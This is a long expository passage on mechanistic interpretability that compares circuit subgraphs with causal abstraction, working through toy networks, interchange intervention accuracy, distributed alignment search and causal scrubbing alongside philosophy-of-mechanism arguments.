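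On the base (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair is equal and the second isn't, so C is 0. Copying p1 and p2 from a source whose first pair is (0, 1) makes p equal to 1. Now p and q match, so y falls to 0 and C becomes 1. H gives the same result, since setting B1 to 0 makes it equal to B2. The test can fail if the researcher copies only p1. With the base (1, 0, 1, 0) and a source whose first pair is again (0, 1), B1 is 0 in both inputs, so H predicts no change. But p1 drops from 1 to 0 while p2 stays at 0, so p becomes 0, as it would for an equal pair, and the network's answer flips.

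Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment of this kind breaks down into three operations. The researcher drops some variables (here the second hidden layer), merges groups of variables into single ones (p1 and p2 become one), and merges values (the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "unequal"). For a larger version of the task, with three shapes instead of two numbers, they built a network by hand and checked with code that it agreed with the algorithm on all 81 inputs, all 6,561 ways to pair a base with one source, and all 531,441 ways to combine a base with a separate source for each of the two intermediate variables.

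The rule against overlapping groups excludes the adding network, because S and the separate contribution of x3 both depend on h1 and h2. If the researcher assigns both units to S, swapping them gives the last row of the table, an output of 5 where H predicts 11. Geiger and colleagues consider such overlap normal in real networks, where a concept usually spreads over many neurons that also take part in other concepts. To handle it, they first rewrite the layer in new coordinates, using a reversible map. In the adding network, the new coordinates are (h1 + h2)/2, (h1 − h2)/2 and h3. S is then a single coordinate, and the ordinary definition applies. In the old coordinates, setting S to 5 means setting h1 to 5 + (h1 − h2)/2 and h2 to 5 − (h1 − h2)/2, an edit that depends on the units' current values.

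### Scoring a partial match

Exact transformation either holds or it doesn't, and trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm on every intervention. Geiger and colleagues define a graded version, in which the researcher chooses a measure of similarity between high-level states, a probability distribution over the interventions to test, and a statistic to summarise the results, such as the average. Some earlier work on approximate abstraction used the largest error instead of the average, which suits cases where a single bad mismatch matters. Geiger and colleagues vary these choices to bring many other methods into the same framework, and they restate the claim that a subgraph suffices for a task as a claim about abstraction.

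The most common score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA:

IIA = E over i ~ P of 1[ out(τ(L_i)) = out(H_ω(i)) ]

Here L_i is the network after intervention i, P is the distribution over interventions, "out" picks the output variable, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. To compute the score for the S model, a researcher draws many pairs of base and source inputs, copies the value of S from the source run into the base run in the network, sets S to its source value in H, and counts how often the two outputs match. If base and source are always the same input, no value changes and the score reduces to ordinary accuracy.

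The IIA can be calculated exactly for the adding network. There are 1,000 inputs made of three digits, and so a million pairs of base and source. If S is aligned with the average of h1 and h2, the outputs match for all million pairs and the IIA is 100%. If S is aligned with h1 alone, the outputs match only when the change in x1 + x2 is −3 times the change in x3. This holds for 28,292 pairs, so the IIA is 2.8%.

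A useless alignment can also get a high IIA. In the network that compares pairs, B1 has the same value in base and source half the time, and H then predicts that the answer won't change. Aligning B1 with a unit that has no effect would therefore give an IIA of 50%. An IIA is only informative when compared with the score a useless alignment would get, which depends on how often the tested swaps should change the answer.

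### An early test on BERT

One of the first large tests of these ideas on a language model used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger and others began by training BERT, an early transformer, on a synthetic dataset called MQNLI. In one example from the dataset, the first sentence is "every baker happily eats some stale bread", the second is "some angry baker does not eat some bread", and the correct label is contradiction.

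The high-level model was a tree taken from *natural logic*, a way of reasoning directly on phrases. The tree first compares the matching words of the two sentences; "stale bread", for example, is narrower than "bread". It then computes the relation between each larger phrase and its counterpart, moving up through the object, the verb phrase and the negation to the whole sentences. The tree has 14 intermediate variables, and most of the phrase variables take one of seven relations as their value.

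For each variable, the researchers picked a fixed set of word positions by hand. They then tested 11 of BERT's layers, for a total of 154 experiments that each took a little over an hour. In each experiment, they copied BERT's activation vectors at the chosen positions from a source example into a base example and checked whether the label changed as the tree predicted. They based the success rates on swaps that involved a change of label, which excludes matches that would have occurred even if the swap had no effect.

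BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right. It matched the tree on only some of the intermediate variables, so the researchers concluded that it implements part of the algorithm. A bidirectional LSTM, a simpler and older design that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, showed no sign of the tree's structure.

The result needs careful interpretation because the training data pushed BERT towards the tree. Besides the sentence pairs, the researchers included pairs of the phrases inside them, labelled using the tree. Without those extra examples, accuracy on the test set fell to 54.5%. Because BERT had seen the answers to many of the tree's intermediate steps, finding some of those steps inside it is less surprising than if it had seen only labels for whole sentences.

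The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from the activations. For relations between single content words, the probes were almost 100% accurate at nearly every position. But a probe can only show that the information is there. BERT might not use it, so the swaps test whether it does.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* then takes the reverse approach and trains a network to satisfy the abstraction. The method, interchange intervention training, rewards the network when its output after a swap matches the algorithm's. The hope was that a BERT model that learned to fully represent the phrase relations would solve the task perfectly. Here H is part of the training objective rather than a guess about the network.

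### Distributed alignment search

The BERT experiments moved whole activation vectors, hundreds of numbers at a time. A vector that size may hold several variables at once, just as the pair (h1, h2) holds both S and x3, and copying all of it changes all of them. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for the part of the vector that carries one variable and doesn't require that part to be a set of neurons. It works like this:

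1. Choose H, a place in the network whose activation is a vector of n numbers, and a number k of dimensions to give the variable.
2. Take an orthogonal n × n matrix Q, which rotates the vector onto new axes without changing any lengths or angles.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both vectors. Copy the first k rotated coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
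4. Compare the output with what H gives for the same swap, and adjust Q by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many pairs, the first k axes of Q are the proposed location of the variable, and the IIA says how good the proposal is.

On h1 and h2 with k = 1, the answer is a rotation by 45 degrees, with (1, 1)/√2 as the axis for S. In rotated coordinates, the base state (6, 0) is about (4.24, 4.24) and the source state (5, 5) is about (7.07, 0). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (7.07, 4.24), which rotates back to (8, 2), the state that made the output 11. No other direction in the plane of h1 and h2 gives the right output for every pair of base and source.

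For a more realistic case, Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the task with the two pairs of shapes instead of setting its weights by hand. Inspecting the weights did not show whether the network used the tree-structured algorithm. But when they applied a learned rotation to a hidden layer, they found that the algorithm was a constructive abstraction of the rotated network.

Like a linear probe, DAS finds a direction, but it is trained to change the output correctly rather than to read a value correctly. Unlike an edge search such as ACDC, DAS requires the researcher to specify the algorithm in advance. If the score is low, the algorithm may be wrong, but the researcher may also have searched the wrong layer, allowed too few dimensions, or wrongly assumed that the variable lies along straight axes.

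### How much the alignment may do

The definition of causal abstraction does not require an alignment to be a rotation, or even linear. Most interpretability papers use linear maps because of the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks encode features as directions in activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* drops this restriction and proves that, under what it calls reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. If those assumptions hold, the statement "this network implements H under some alignment" gives almost no information about the network.

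The adding network shows how this can happen. Suppose someone claims that it squares x1 + x2. Their algorithm has two intermediate variables, each computed directly from the inputs: Q = (X1 + X2)² and R = X1 + X2 + 2·X3 − (X1 + X2)². The output is Y = Q + R. The squares cancel, so the algorithm's outputs are always right. On (1, 2, 3), Q is 9, R is 0 and Y is 9. Setting Q to 25, its value on (4, 1, 0), changes Y to 25.

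Suppose the researcher aligns Q with the square of (h1 + h2)/2, and R with 1.5·h1 − 0.5·h2 minus that square. This map can be reversed because x1 + x2 is never negative for digits. The hidden state with Q = 25 and R = 0 is h1 = 15 and h2 = −5, and the network's output there is 22.5 + 2.5 = 25, as the algorithm predicts. The outputs also match for every other pair of digit inputs, so the IIA is 100%. But the network contains no squaring. The researcher put it into the alignment, and the swap introduced it into the network.

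A linear alignment can't do this, because no direction in the hidden layer varies with the square of x1 + x2. Some algorithms fail under every alignment. The T model does, because the hidden layer can't distinguish inputs that the T model treats differently. The theorem must therefore rest on an assumption that excludes such cases. Algorithms are easier to rule out when a network discards information early. But a large model's residual stream may keep much of its input for many layers, and a flexible enough map can rearrange whatever information is there.

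Allowing only linear maps prevents the problem, but a linear search will miss any variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Without this restriction, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity in the map is acceptable for a given gain in accuracy. This is the dilemma that the paper's title refers to. The paper concludes that causal abstraction is not enough without assumptions about how networks encode information.

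Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, worry that the linear hypothesis is too restrictive. They want a theory that allows any reversible change of coordinates, including non-linear ones learned by a second network. They think experiments can show whether a particular set of coordinates is useful. The squaring example is awkward for this position because it passes all the experiments that the framework provides.

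Geiger, Harding and Icard trace this worry to philosophers' attempts to say when a physical system, such as a brain, carries out a computation. An early answer required only some mapping from the system's states to the computation's states that preserved the transitions between them. Critics argued that such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers responded with a stricter account, in which the system must divide into parts whose causal relations match the structure of the computation. Causal abstraction builds on that idea and uses interventions to make "causal relations" precise. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that looser limits on the mapping allow too many claims about what a system represents, and they suggest judging mappings by how well they support generalisation and prediction.

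That proposal helps with one kind of bad alignment. A very flexible map that memorizes the right answers for its training pairs will fail on new pairs. The squaring map won't fail, since it is exact for all digits, so the objection to it has to be that the map itself does computation. Researchers have met this problem before with probes. An arbitrarily powerful probe measures only whether information is present, while a probe from a limited class measures how easily it can be extracted. It seems reasonable to treat abstraction claims the same way and make the class of maps part of the claim. "The adding network implements the S model under a rotation" is a substantive claim, and it doesn't hold for the squaring algorithm or the T model. It doesn't explain why rotations are the right class, and for large models nobody has a settled answer to that question.

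### When the inputs are too narrow

A different difficulty arises even with the simplest possible maps. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. One hidden unit, u, copies x1, another copies x2, and the output copies u. So x1 determines the output, and x2 has no effect on it. But suppose we consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Let H be a chain of three variables in which each copies the one before, and align them in order with x2, u and the output. On (0, 0), setting u to 1 makes the network's output 1, and setting the second variable of H to 1 makes the third one 1. All the other tests pass too, so H counts as a valid abstraction, in which x2 causes the output. The mistake only shows on an input such as (1, 0), where the network outputs 1 and H predicts 0.

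H names the wrong cause, even if we limit it to inputs where x1 = x2. The two models always agree on the inputs under study, so adding that condition makes all of H's predictions true. One could argue that this is enough, since an explanation may reasonably be limited to typical inputs if it states its limits. But people want a mechanism largely so that they can predict what happens on inputs they haven't tried.

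No test on a fixed set of inputs can rule out different behavior on other inputs, because for any network and any such set, one can construct another network that behaves the same on the set and differently on one further input. Every causal method, not just causal abstraction, therefore relies on some assumption about inputs. But the more specific objection in the two-input case is that H gets the mechanism wrong even on the inputs where it passes, and the formal definition doesn't reflect this.

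A DAS search could run into a similar problem in the adding network. Suppose the search covers all three hidden units and the inputs are digits, so h3 is always 0. The direction (1, 1, 0) still carries S, and (1, 1, 2) appears to carry it too. Moving S from input (4, 1, 0) to input (1, 2, 3) along this second direction gives h1 ≈ 6.67, h2 ≈ 0.67 and h3 ≈ 1.33, and the output is again 11. Both directions score perfectly on every pair of digit inputs. But the second writes a nonzero value into h3, which no digit input does, and someone who trusted the score would report that h3 helps to carry S.

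A wider range of inputs distinguishes the two directions. With (12, 0, 0) as the source, S is 12, so H gives 12 + 6 = 18 on the base (1, 2, 3). The network gives 18 with the first direction and 20 with the second.

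## Why being a part differs from being an abstraction

A subgraph is part of a network in roughly the way that the molecules in the left half of a balloon are part of the gas inside it. It contains some of the network's nodes, with their activations, and leaves out the rest. A high-level causal model is more like the temperature of the gas, a single number that describes all the molecules at once and is the same for a vast number of different molecular arrangements. Similarly, the model may cover the whole network while treating many different activation patterns as the same state.

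Both searches can produce a small diagram with an arrow from the inputs to a single node and another from that node to the output. The diagram alone doesn't show whether the node is one component of the network or a variable that summarises several. This difference can matter even in networks with two hidden units.

### A faithful part that is not an abstraction

The *OR network* has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden units that do the same job:

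- A = x1 AND x2
- B = x1 AND x2
- y = A OR B

The output is 1 on the input (1, 1) and 0 on the other three. If B is zero-ablated, y equals A and all four outputs are still correct, so the subgraph that keeps only A and its connections is perfectly faithful. ACDC would return such a subgraph. With (1, 1) as the normal input and (0, 0) as the corrupted one, it deletes the edge into y from whichever hidden unit it tests first, because the other unit keeps the output at 1. It then has to keep the edge it tests second.

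But suppose the researcher runs the input (1, 1) and sets A to 0. The subgraph outputs 0, because nothing else in it can turn the output on. The full network outputs 1, because B is still 1. The subgraph gives the right output on every ordinary input, but it wrongly predicts the effect of changing the only hidden unit it contains.

Interchange interventions measure the same failure. Suppose the high-level model has one intermediate variable, V = X1 AND X2, and the output Y = V. With four possible base inputs and four possible source inputs, there are 16 pairs. The table groups the pairs by the value of x1 AND x2 in each input.

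| x1 AND x2 in the base | x1 AND x2 in the source | Number of pairs | Y when V comes from the source | y when A comes from the source | y when A and B come from the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If V is aligned with A alone, the network matches the high-level model on 13 of the 16 pairs, an interchange intervention accuracy of about 81%. If V is aligned with A and B together, it matches on all 16. A unit with no effect on the output would still match on 10 pairs, because the output should change in only six. Copying A alone produces the right change in three of those six.

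The diagram with one hidden node is a correct abstraction of the OR network if the node stands for the pair of units, but not if it stands for A alone. We can define the node's value V as 1 whenever at least one of the two units is 1. Setting A to 0 on the input (1, 1) then leaves the pair in the state (0, 1), so V is still 1 and the high-level model correctly predicts that the output stays at 1.

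### When a part is also an abstraction

Some subgraphs are abstractions of the whole network too, and it is possible to say exactly when. Let K be the nodes that the subgraph keeps and O the nodes it omits. Write N_K(x, i) for the values of the kept nodes, including the output, when the network runs on input x and a researcher makes the intervention i on some of those nodes. The subgraph is the same network with the omitted nodes held at their ablation values, o\*. With each kept node standing for itself, the subgraph is an abstraction of the network if and only if

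N_K(x, i) = N_K(x, i, O ← o\*), for every input x and every intervention i in scope

In other words, ablating the omitted components must not affect the kept ones, however the researcher intervenes on those. A faithfulness test checks this equation only at the output, and only without an intervention i. The OR network satisfies the equation in that case but violates it when i sets A to 0 on the input (1, 1).

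When the inputs are digits, h3 stays at 0 whatever a researcher does to h1 or h2, so the adding network meets the full condition. A subgraph without h3 is then both a part of the network and an abstraction of it.

Redundancy like that in the OR network is one way to break the condition. Another is a backup component that outputs 0 in normal operation and takes over only when a kept component fails. Ablating the backup changes nothing on any ordinary input, so a faithfulness test can't detect it. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues ran on their IOI circuit is designed to catch such cases. It removes the same kept components from both the circuit and the network and compares the results.

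Whether a subgraph counts as an abstraction depends on which interventions are in scope. If the researcher allows no interventions except the choice of input, the condition comes close to faithfulness, and almost any faithful subgraph will count. The more of the subgraph's components the researcher allows to change, the more of the network's responses to interventions it has to match. So if a paper calls a subgraph an abstraction without naming the interventions, readers can't tell how strong the claim is.

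### An abstraction of a network with nothing to spare

The opposite case is a network that has a simple abstraction but no removable parts. Take the first half of the pair-comparing network from the previous section and add up its two units to get the output:

- p1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- p2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- y = p1 + p2

With inputs of 0 or 1, y is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the high-level model has a variable U that is 1 when X1 and X2 differ and 0 otherwise, and its output is Y = U. If we align U with p1 and p2 together, the network's output matches the high-level model's on all 16 interchange pairs.

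Under zero ablation, though, every part is necessary. Without p1 the network gets (1, 0) wrong, and without p2 it gets (0, 1) wrong. Cutting only the connection from x2 to p1 makes p1 equal x1, and the network then wrongly outputs 1 on (1, 1). The smallest faithful subgraph is therefore the whole network, with all six edges. The high-level model is still simpler, because it merges states. The hidden units can be in the states (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and U treats the last two as the same. The S model of the adding network is another example, since it needs both h1 and h2.

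Geiger and colleagues give a case where the gap is wider. The algorithm is again the pair-comparing one, which computes B1 and B2 (whether each pair is equal) and then checks whether they match. The system under study has a variable d1 that is 1 when the first pair is equal, and a variable d2 that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies d2 and nothing depends on d1, so ablating d1 would have no effect, and there would be no reason to keep it in a subgraph search.

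The algorithm is nevertheless an abstraction of this system after a reversible change of variables, in which B1 is d1, and B2 is 1 when d1 and d2 are equal. To set B1 to 0, the researcher has to set d1 to 0 and also replace the function that computes d2 with one that ignores the first pair and outputs 1 when the second pair is unequal. The output then changes just as the algorithm predicts. So the abstraction gives a causal role to B1, although d1 is idle, and the intervention on B1 has the right effect only because the researcher also rewrites d2, which determines the output.

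Geiger and colleagues propose the principle "no computation without abstraction", under which a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system, possibly after such a change of variables. They are also inclined to accept the converse, that any such abstraction counts as an implementation, because a researcher can use it to control the system in the algorithm's terms. They acknowledge that one might feel strongly that this particular system does not run the algorithm. If the goal is to explain one precisely specified input-output behaviour, they find it hard to see what more anyone could demand, but predicting what the system will do with new kinds of input requires a mapping that fits how the system itself works.

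This reply is reasonable, but it gives the network's parts more importance than the definition of abstraction does. The example seems wrong because d1 contributes nothing to the answer, which is a fact about the system's components.

### What makes a component part of a mechanism

Philosophers of science have also studied when a component belongs to a mechanism. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, describe a mechanism as a collection of entities whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. Their main example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. Only some of its neurons and muscles contribute to this response, and those are *constitutively relevant* to it. Each mechanism is for a particular thing the worm does, not for the worm as a whole,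 just as interpretability researchers look for the circuit for a task and not the circuit of a model.

They also use this relation to define levels. A neuron is at a lower level than the worm's retreat because it is a relevant component of the retreat. Levels in this sense order a mechanism and its components, rather than ranking everything by size.

In 2007 Craver proposed a test for relevance called *mutual manipulability*. A component's activity is relevant to what a system does if the component is part of the system, changing the component's activity changes what the system does, and changing what the system does changes the component's activity. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they ablate an attention head to see whether the model's answer changes and then give the model the task and record what the head does.

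Critics argued that the last part of the test is incoherent. Craver had borrowed James Woodward's notion of an *ideal intervention*, which changes one thing and can affect a second thing only through the first. But the worm's retreat consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change the retreat without changing what some of the parts do. Any intervention on the whole therefore affects the parts directly. It also can't affect them through the whole, since wholes don't cause their own parts. As the philosopher David Lewis pointed out, saying a sentence doesn't cause the speaker to say its first half.

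Craver and colleagues reply that experimenters who seem to be intervening on the whole are really intervening on its starting conditions. They tap the worm's head, record from a neuron, and watch for the retreat. The *matched interlevel experiments* test restates the old one in these terms. A component is relevant to the process that leads from an input to an output if:

1. blocking the component while supplying the input prevents or alters the output;
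2. stimulating the component produces the output;
3. supplying the input activates the component when the output occurs;
4. the component's activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all of these experiments.

The last condition rules out a neuron that fires in oscillating bursts when something touches the worm but makes the worm turn only when an experimenter forces the neuron to fire steadily at 80 spikes per second. Interchange interventions suit this condition well because they give a component only values that it takes on real inputs, whereas zero ablation can put a component in a state that no input produces.

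According to Craver and colleagues, the four conditions together show that the component lies causally between the input and the output. They connect this to causal mediation analysis, which is where circuit researchers got the indirect effect they measure.

In the OR network, unit A meets every condition except the first. Setting A to 1 on the input (0, 0) turns the output on, and on (1, 1) both A and the output are active. But setting A to 0 on (1, 1) has no effect on the output, because B keeps it on. A can still be a part of the mechanism, because Craver and colleagues offer the four conditions as sufficient, not necessary. Their example is the kidneys. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself, so removing one normally makes no visible difference, but both are parts of the mechanism.

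By the same reasoning, the mechanism in the OR network includes both A and B. A search for the smallest faithful subgraph drops one of them, which is like describing how the body regulates its blood and mentioning only one kidney. So a faithful subgraph is part of the network but may not contain the whole mechanism. A component may be missing from a published circuit only because another component does the same thing.

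The test can also miss parts that don't respond to the input. A bicycle won't work without its bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that joins the pedals, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket and stimulating the bracket doesn't drive the bicycle. The nearest equivalent in a transformer would be a head with the same output on every prompt in the dataset. A search that used mean ablation would drop this head because the ablation wouldn't change its output, but a search that used zero ablation might have to keep it.

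### Objections to the reply

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the reply gives up what made the original test interesting. Tapping the worm's head changes the input to the retreat but not the relation between input and output. Changing that relation would require something like rewiring the worm. In their view, the new test only looks for causal relations between an input and an output, and standard methods for that already exist.

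They also object that the test can never show that something is *not* a component, because it gives only a sufficient condition. Craver had used the original version to exclude changes in blood flow, which brain scanners routinely pick up during mental tasks, arguing that preventing the extra blood flow wouldn't stop someone performing the task. Circuit researchers also need to exclude parts, because proposing a subgraph means claiming which parts of the network to leave out as well as which to keep.

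Their counterexample should worry anyone who averages over a dataset. A system has a component Φ, a second component Ω that always follows the input, and a background condition with three settings:

- In setting 1, Φ is on whatever the input, and the output requires both Φ and Ω. Blocking Φ therefore stops the output.
- In setting 2, switching Φ on is enough to produce the output.
- In setting 3, Φ follows the input, but the output depends only on Ω.

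Each experiment in the test succeeds in one of the settings, and the values of Φ match across them, but the input does not affect the output through Φ in any setting. Something similar could happen with an attention head that responds to the names on some prompts and influences the answer only on others. If a researcher measured the connections into and out of the head separately, averaging each over all the prompts, both could look important even though the head never carried information from the names to the answer. Testing the whole path on the same prompts would reveal this.

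Baumgartner and Casini turn the earlier objection into a definition. In their *No De-Coupling* theory, a part is a component of a phenomenon if it belongs to some minimal set of the phenomenon's parts such that no cause can change the phenomenon without also changing at least one part in the set. Both kidneys count as components, though possibly not in the same minimal set. The bicycle's bracket doesn't count, because it shares no causes with the bicycle's movement. Researchers can only gather evidence that a set meets this condition, because the search for a cause that changes the phenomenon but not the set is open-ended.

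A high-level variable is tied to its units just as tightly. In the OR network, V can't change unless A or B does. But the critics' objection doesn't apply to causal abstraction, which doesn't require V to cause anything in A or B. Under the alignment, setting V to 0 means setting both A and B to 0. The drawback is that the meaning of "intervening on V" depends entirely on the alignment. In the system with the idle variable d1, intervening meant replacing the function that computed the answer.

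Moving from a neuron to its ion channels means moving to smaller things, while moving from a network to its high-level model means describing the same thing more coarsely. Writers on interpretability sometimes treat these two relations as one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanisms nested within mechanisms, as when the opening and closing of ion channels explains a neuron's firing. It argues that no level is privileged, which may well be right, but then cites causal abstraction as a framework that reflects this pluralism. The two relations can coincide, as they do where V stands for a pair of units that includes A. They don't coincide when a variable lies along a rotated direction, because then no set of units corresponds to it.

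### Leaving out and redescribing

Someone could object that a part and an abstraction are not so different, because a subgraph omits detail and omitting detail is what abstraction means. The formal theory seems to support this objection, since dropping variables is one of the three operations that make up a constructive abstraction. A subgraph would then be an abstraction that uses only that operation.

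But dropping a variable from a model keeps its effect on the output, while ablating a component in a network removes that effect. To drop B from the model of the OR network, we substitute its function into the formula for y. The result is A = x1 AND x2 and y = A OR (x1 AND x2), with arrows running directly from the inputs to y. This model correctly predicts that setting A to 0 on the input (1, 1) leaves the output at 1. Ablating B instead gives y = A, which predicts 0.

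The same is true of the larger network that compares two pairs. Geiger and colleagues assign no high-level variable to its second hidden layer, but the layer still runs whenever they test the alignment. If a researcher zero-ablated it, the network would output 0, meaning "alike", on all 16 inputs and would be right on only 8.

Philosophers who study mechanisms have had a similar debate about how much an explanation may leave out. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) argue that a model can explain how something works without describing every detail, as long as it reveals something about the underlying mechanism. By this standard, the subgraph containing A is a good partial explanation, because it shows that A is one of the units that can turn the output on. It would be wrong only if it were presented as the full account of how the network computes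 y.

Siegel and Craver also hold that redescribing a fact doesn't explain it. Saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue" only restates that it makes people sleep. The ideal gas law can help explain why a balloon popped when heated with a hair dryer, but it can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it is a more exact statement of that fact. The high-level model Y = X1 AND X2, with no intermediate variable, has the same weakness. It gives the same output as the OR network on every input and qualifies as an abstraction, but it contains no information about how the network computes that output.

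Adding V helps only because of the alignment, which locates the value of x1 AND x2 in A and B together. This implies that a researcher has to change both to turn the output off. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook call breaking a behaviour into sub-functions *decomposition*, and assigning a sub-function to a part of the system *localization*. An algorithm without an alignment provides decomposition but not localization.

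Woodward is more accepting of models that leave out the machinery. He argues that a network model of how people retrieve memories from partial cues can be explanatory even though it ignores most neural detail, provided it captures the dependencies in real neural structures. Siegel and Craver respond that they agree if the model represents how the mechanism is organised, and disagree only if it summarises inputs and outputs. The remaining disagreement is small. For neural networks, it suggests testing whether the high-level model correctly predicts the effects of interventions inside the network as well as behaviour on new inputs.

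The objection that a subgraph is already an abstraction is correct when the omitted components make no difference under any intervention in scope, as with h3 on digits. Folding in the omitted components and ablating them then produce the same model. To show that they make no difference in a language model, a researcher would have to intervene on the kept components while the rest of the network is still running.

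## Attempts to unite the two readings

A researcher can turn any faithful subgraph into an abstraction of the network by choosing a suitable high-level causal model. *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), an early version of the theory, treated circuit explanations as a special case of causal abstraction. In the later version, Geiger and colleagues work out how to construct the high-level model and present the theory as a "common language" for activation patching, ablation, circuit analysis and several other methods. If they are right, a claim about a subgraph is also a claim about a high-level causal model, and the two readings of "circuit" may not need to be separated.

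### A causal model with a switch

The high-level model has three variables. X is the network's input and Y is its output. Z is a switch, which is 0 when the network runs normally and 1 when the researcher has cut every connection outside the subgraph, so that those connections carry replacement values. Let L(x) be the network's ordinary output on the input x, and let f(x) be the output that the subgraph is supposed to preserve on the task's inputs. The rule for Y is:

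- Y = L(x) if Z = 0
- Y = f(x) if Z = 1 and x is one of the task's inputs
- Y is undefined if Z = 1 and x is any other input

The maps τ and ω connect this model to the network. From a complete state of the network, τ copies the input to X and the output to Y. It sets Z to 0 if the components that receive a cut connection have the values they would normally have on that input, and to 1 otherwise. The map ω covers only two kinds of intervention. It maps choosing an input in the network to choosing the same input in the high-level model, and it maps cutting the connections to setting Z to 1.

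For an exact transformation, the network and the high-level model must reach matching states under each of these interventions. When the researcher only chooses an input, the outputs match automatically, because Y is then defined as the network's output. When the researcher also cuts the connections, the network gives the subgraph's output and the high-level model gives f(x). These match on every task input exactly when the subgraph preserves the behaviour. The subgraph is therefore faithful exactly when this three-variable model is an exact transformation of the network.

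The OR network has two hidden units, A and B, which both compute x1 AND x2, and it outputs y = A OR B. Suppose a researcher keeps A and feeds zeros through the connections into and out of B. On the input (1, 1), B changes from 1 to 0, so τ sets Z to 1, and y stays 1. The high-level model with X = (1, 1) and Z = 1 also outputs 1.

The other three inputs show a small flaw in the definition. B is already 0 on them, so the cut changes nothing that τ depends on, and τ sets Z to 0 while the high-level model has Z at 1. The outputs still agree, and adding a variable that records whether the connections are cut would fix the mismatch. The problem should be rare with mean ablation, because an average seldom exactly equals a component's normal value.

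This result is consistent with the earlier finding that the subgraph containing A is not an abstraction of the OR network. That finding depended on setting A to 0 while the rest of the network was running. Here, ω assigns no counterpart to that intervention, so the three-variable model makes no prediction about it.

### What the switch leaves out

The three-variable model contains very little information about how the network works. When Z is 0, it computes Y by running the whole network, and when Z is 1, it uses the required answer. It has no variable for x1 AND x2. If the researcher keeps B instead of A, the high-level model stays the same and only the maps change.

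In the adding network, too, the eight edges that ACDC kept satisfy the equivalence, but the three-variable model doesn't show whether the network first computes x1 + x2 or x2 + 2·x3.

Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about *concept erasure*, in which a researcher removes information about a concept, such as "dog", from an activation vector. The erasure worked if the model then captions pictures of dogs wrongly but behaves as before on everything else. Their high-level model for this experiment also has an input, an output and a switch, but no variable for the concept. They write that ablation studies try to find out whether a model uses a concept, but "do not characterize how that concept is used". The same applies to circuits, since a subgraph search has a high-level model with the same structure.

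Other methods correspond to other causal models, some of which contain more information. The smallest model is an input with an arrow to an output. It covers purely behavioural methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's predictions on inputs similar to the one being explained. Causal mediation analysis looks for a set of neurons through which the input's whole effect on the output passes. Its high-level model has three variables: the input, the chosen neurons and the output. The functions connecting these variables include all the other neurons. If no arrow runs directly from input to output, the chosen neurons carry the whole effect.

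In the OR network, A and B together meet this condition, because y = A OR B depends on nothing else. A alone does not, because folding B into the output gives y = A OR (x1 AND x2), which still depends directly on the input. A test on a single pair of inputs can miss this. If the input changes from (1, 1) to (0, 0), A seems to carry the whole effect, because restoring A to 1 brings the output back to 1. But if the input changes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), resetting A to 0 has no effect on the output.

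| Claim about the OR network | High-level model | What a researcher may change |
|---|---|---|
| It outputs 1 only on (1, 1) | X → Y | The input |
| A is enough to produce this behaviour | X → Y ← Z, where Z is the switch | The input, and whether the other connections are cut |
| The input affects y only through A and B | X → Z → Y, where Z is the activations of A and B | The input and those activations |
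| A and B together hold the value of x1 AND x2 | X → V → Y, where V is 0 or 1 | The input and the value of V |

All four high-level models are abstractions of the OR network, but only the one with V describes what the hidden units compute.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing*, a method from a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, comes closer to combining the two readings because the hypothesis it tests both names parts of the network and describes what each part computes. A hypothesis consists of the network's computational graph, a second graph that interprets it, and a correspondence that matches each node of the interpretation to a node of the network. Network nodes without a match are assumed to be unimportant. Unlike an alignment, the correspondence doesn't include a rule for translating activations into values of the high-level variables.

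If a node really computes what the hypothesis claims, its activation on one input should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input for which the claimed value is the same. The method makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset, and start at the network's output.
2. For each node that feeds into the current one and has a match in the interpretation, draw a new input at random from those that give the matched node the same value as the reference input does. Compute the network node by repeating the procedure there, with the new input as its reference.
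3. For nodes without a match, draw one input at random from the whole dataset and use their values on that input.
4. Compute the current node from these replaced values.
5. Repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average performance with that of the untouched network.

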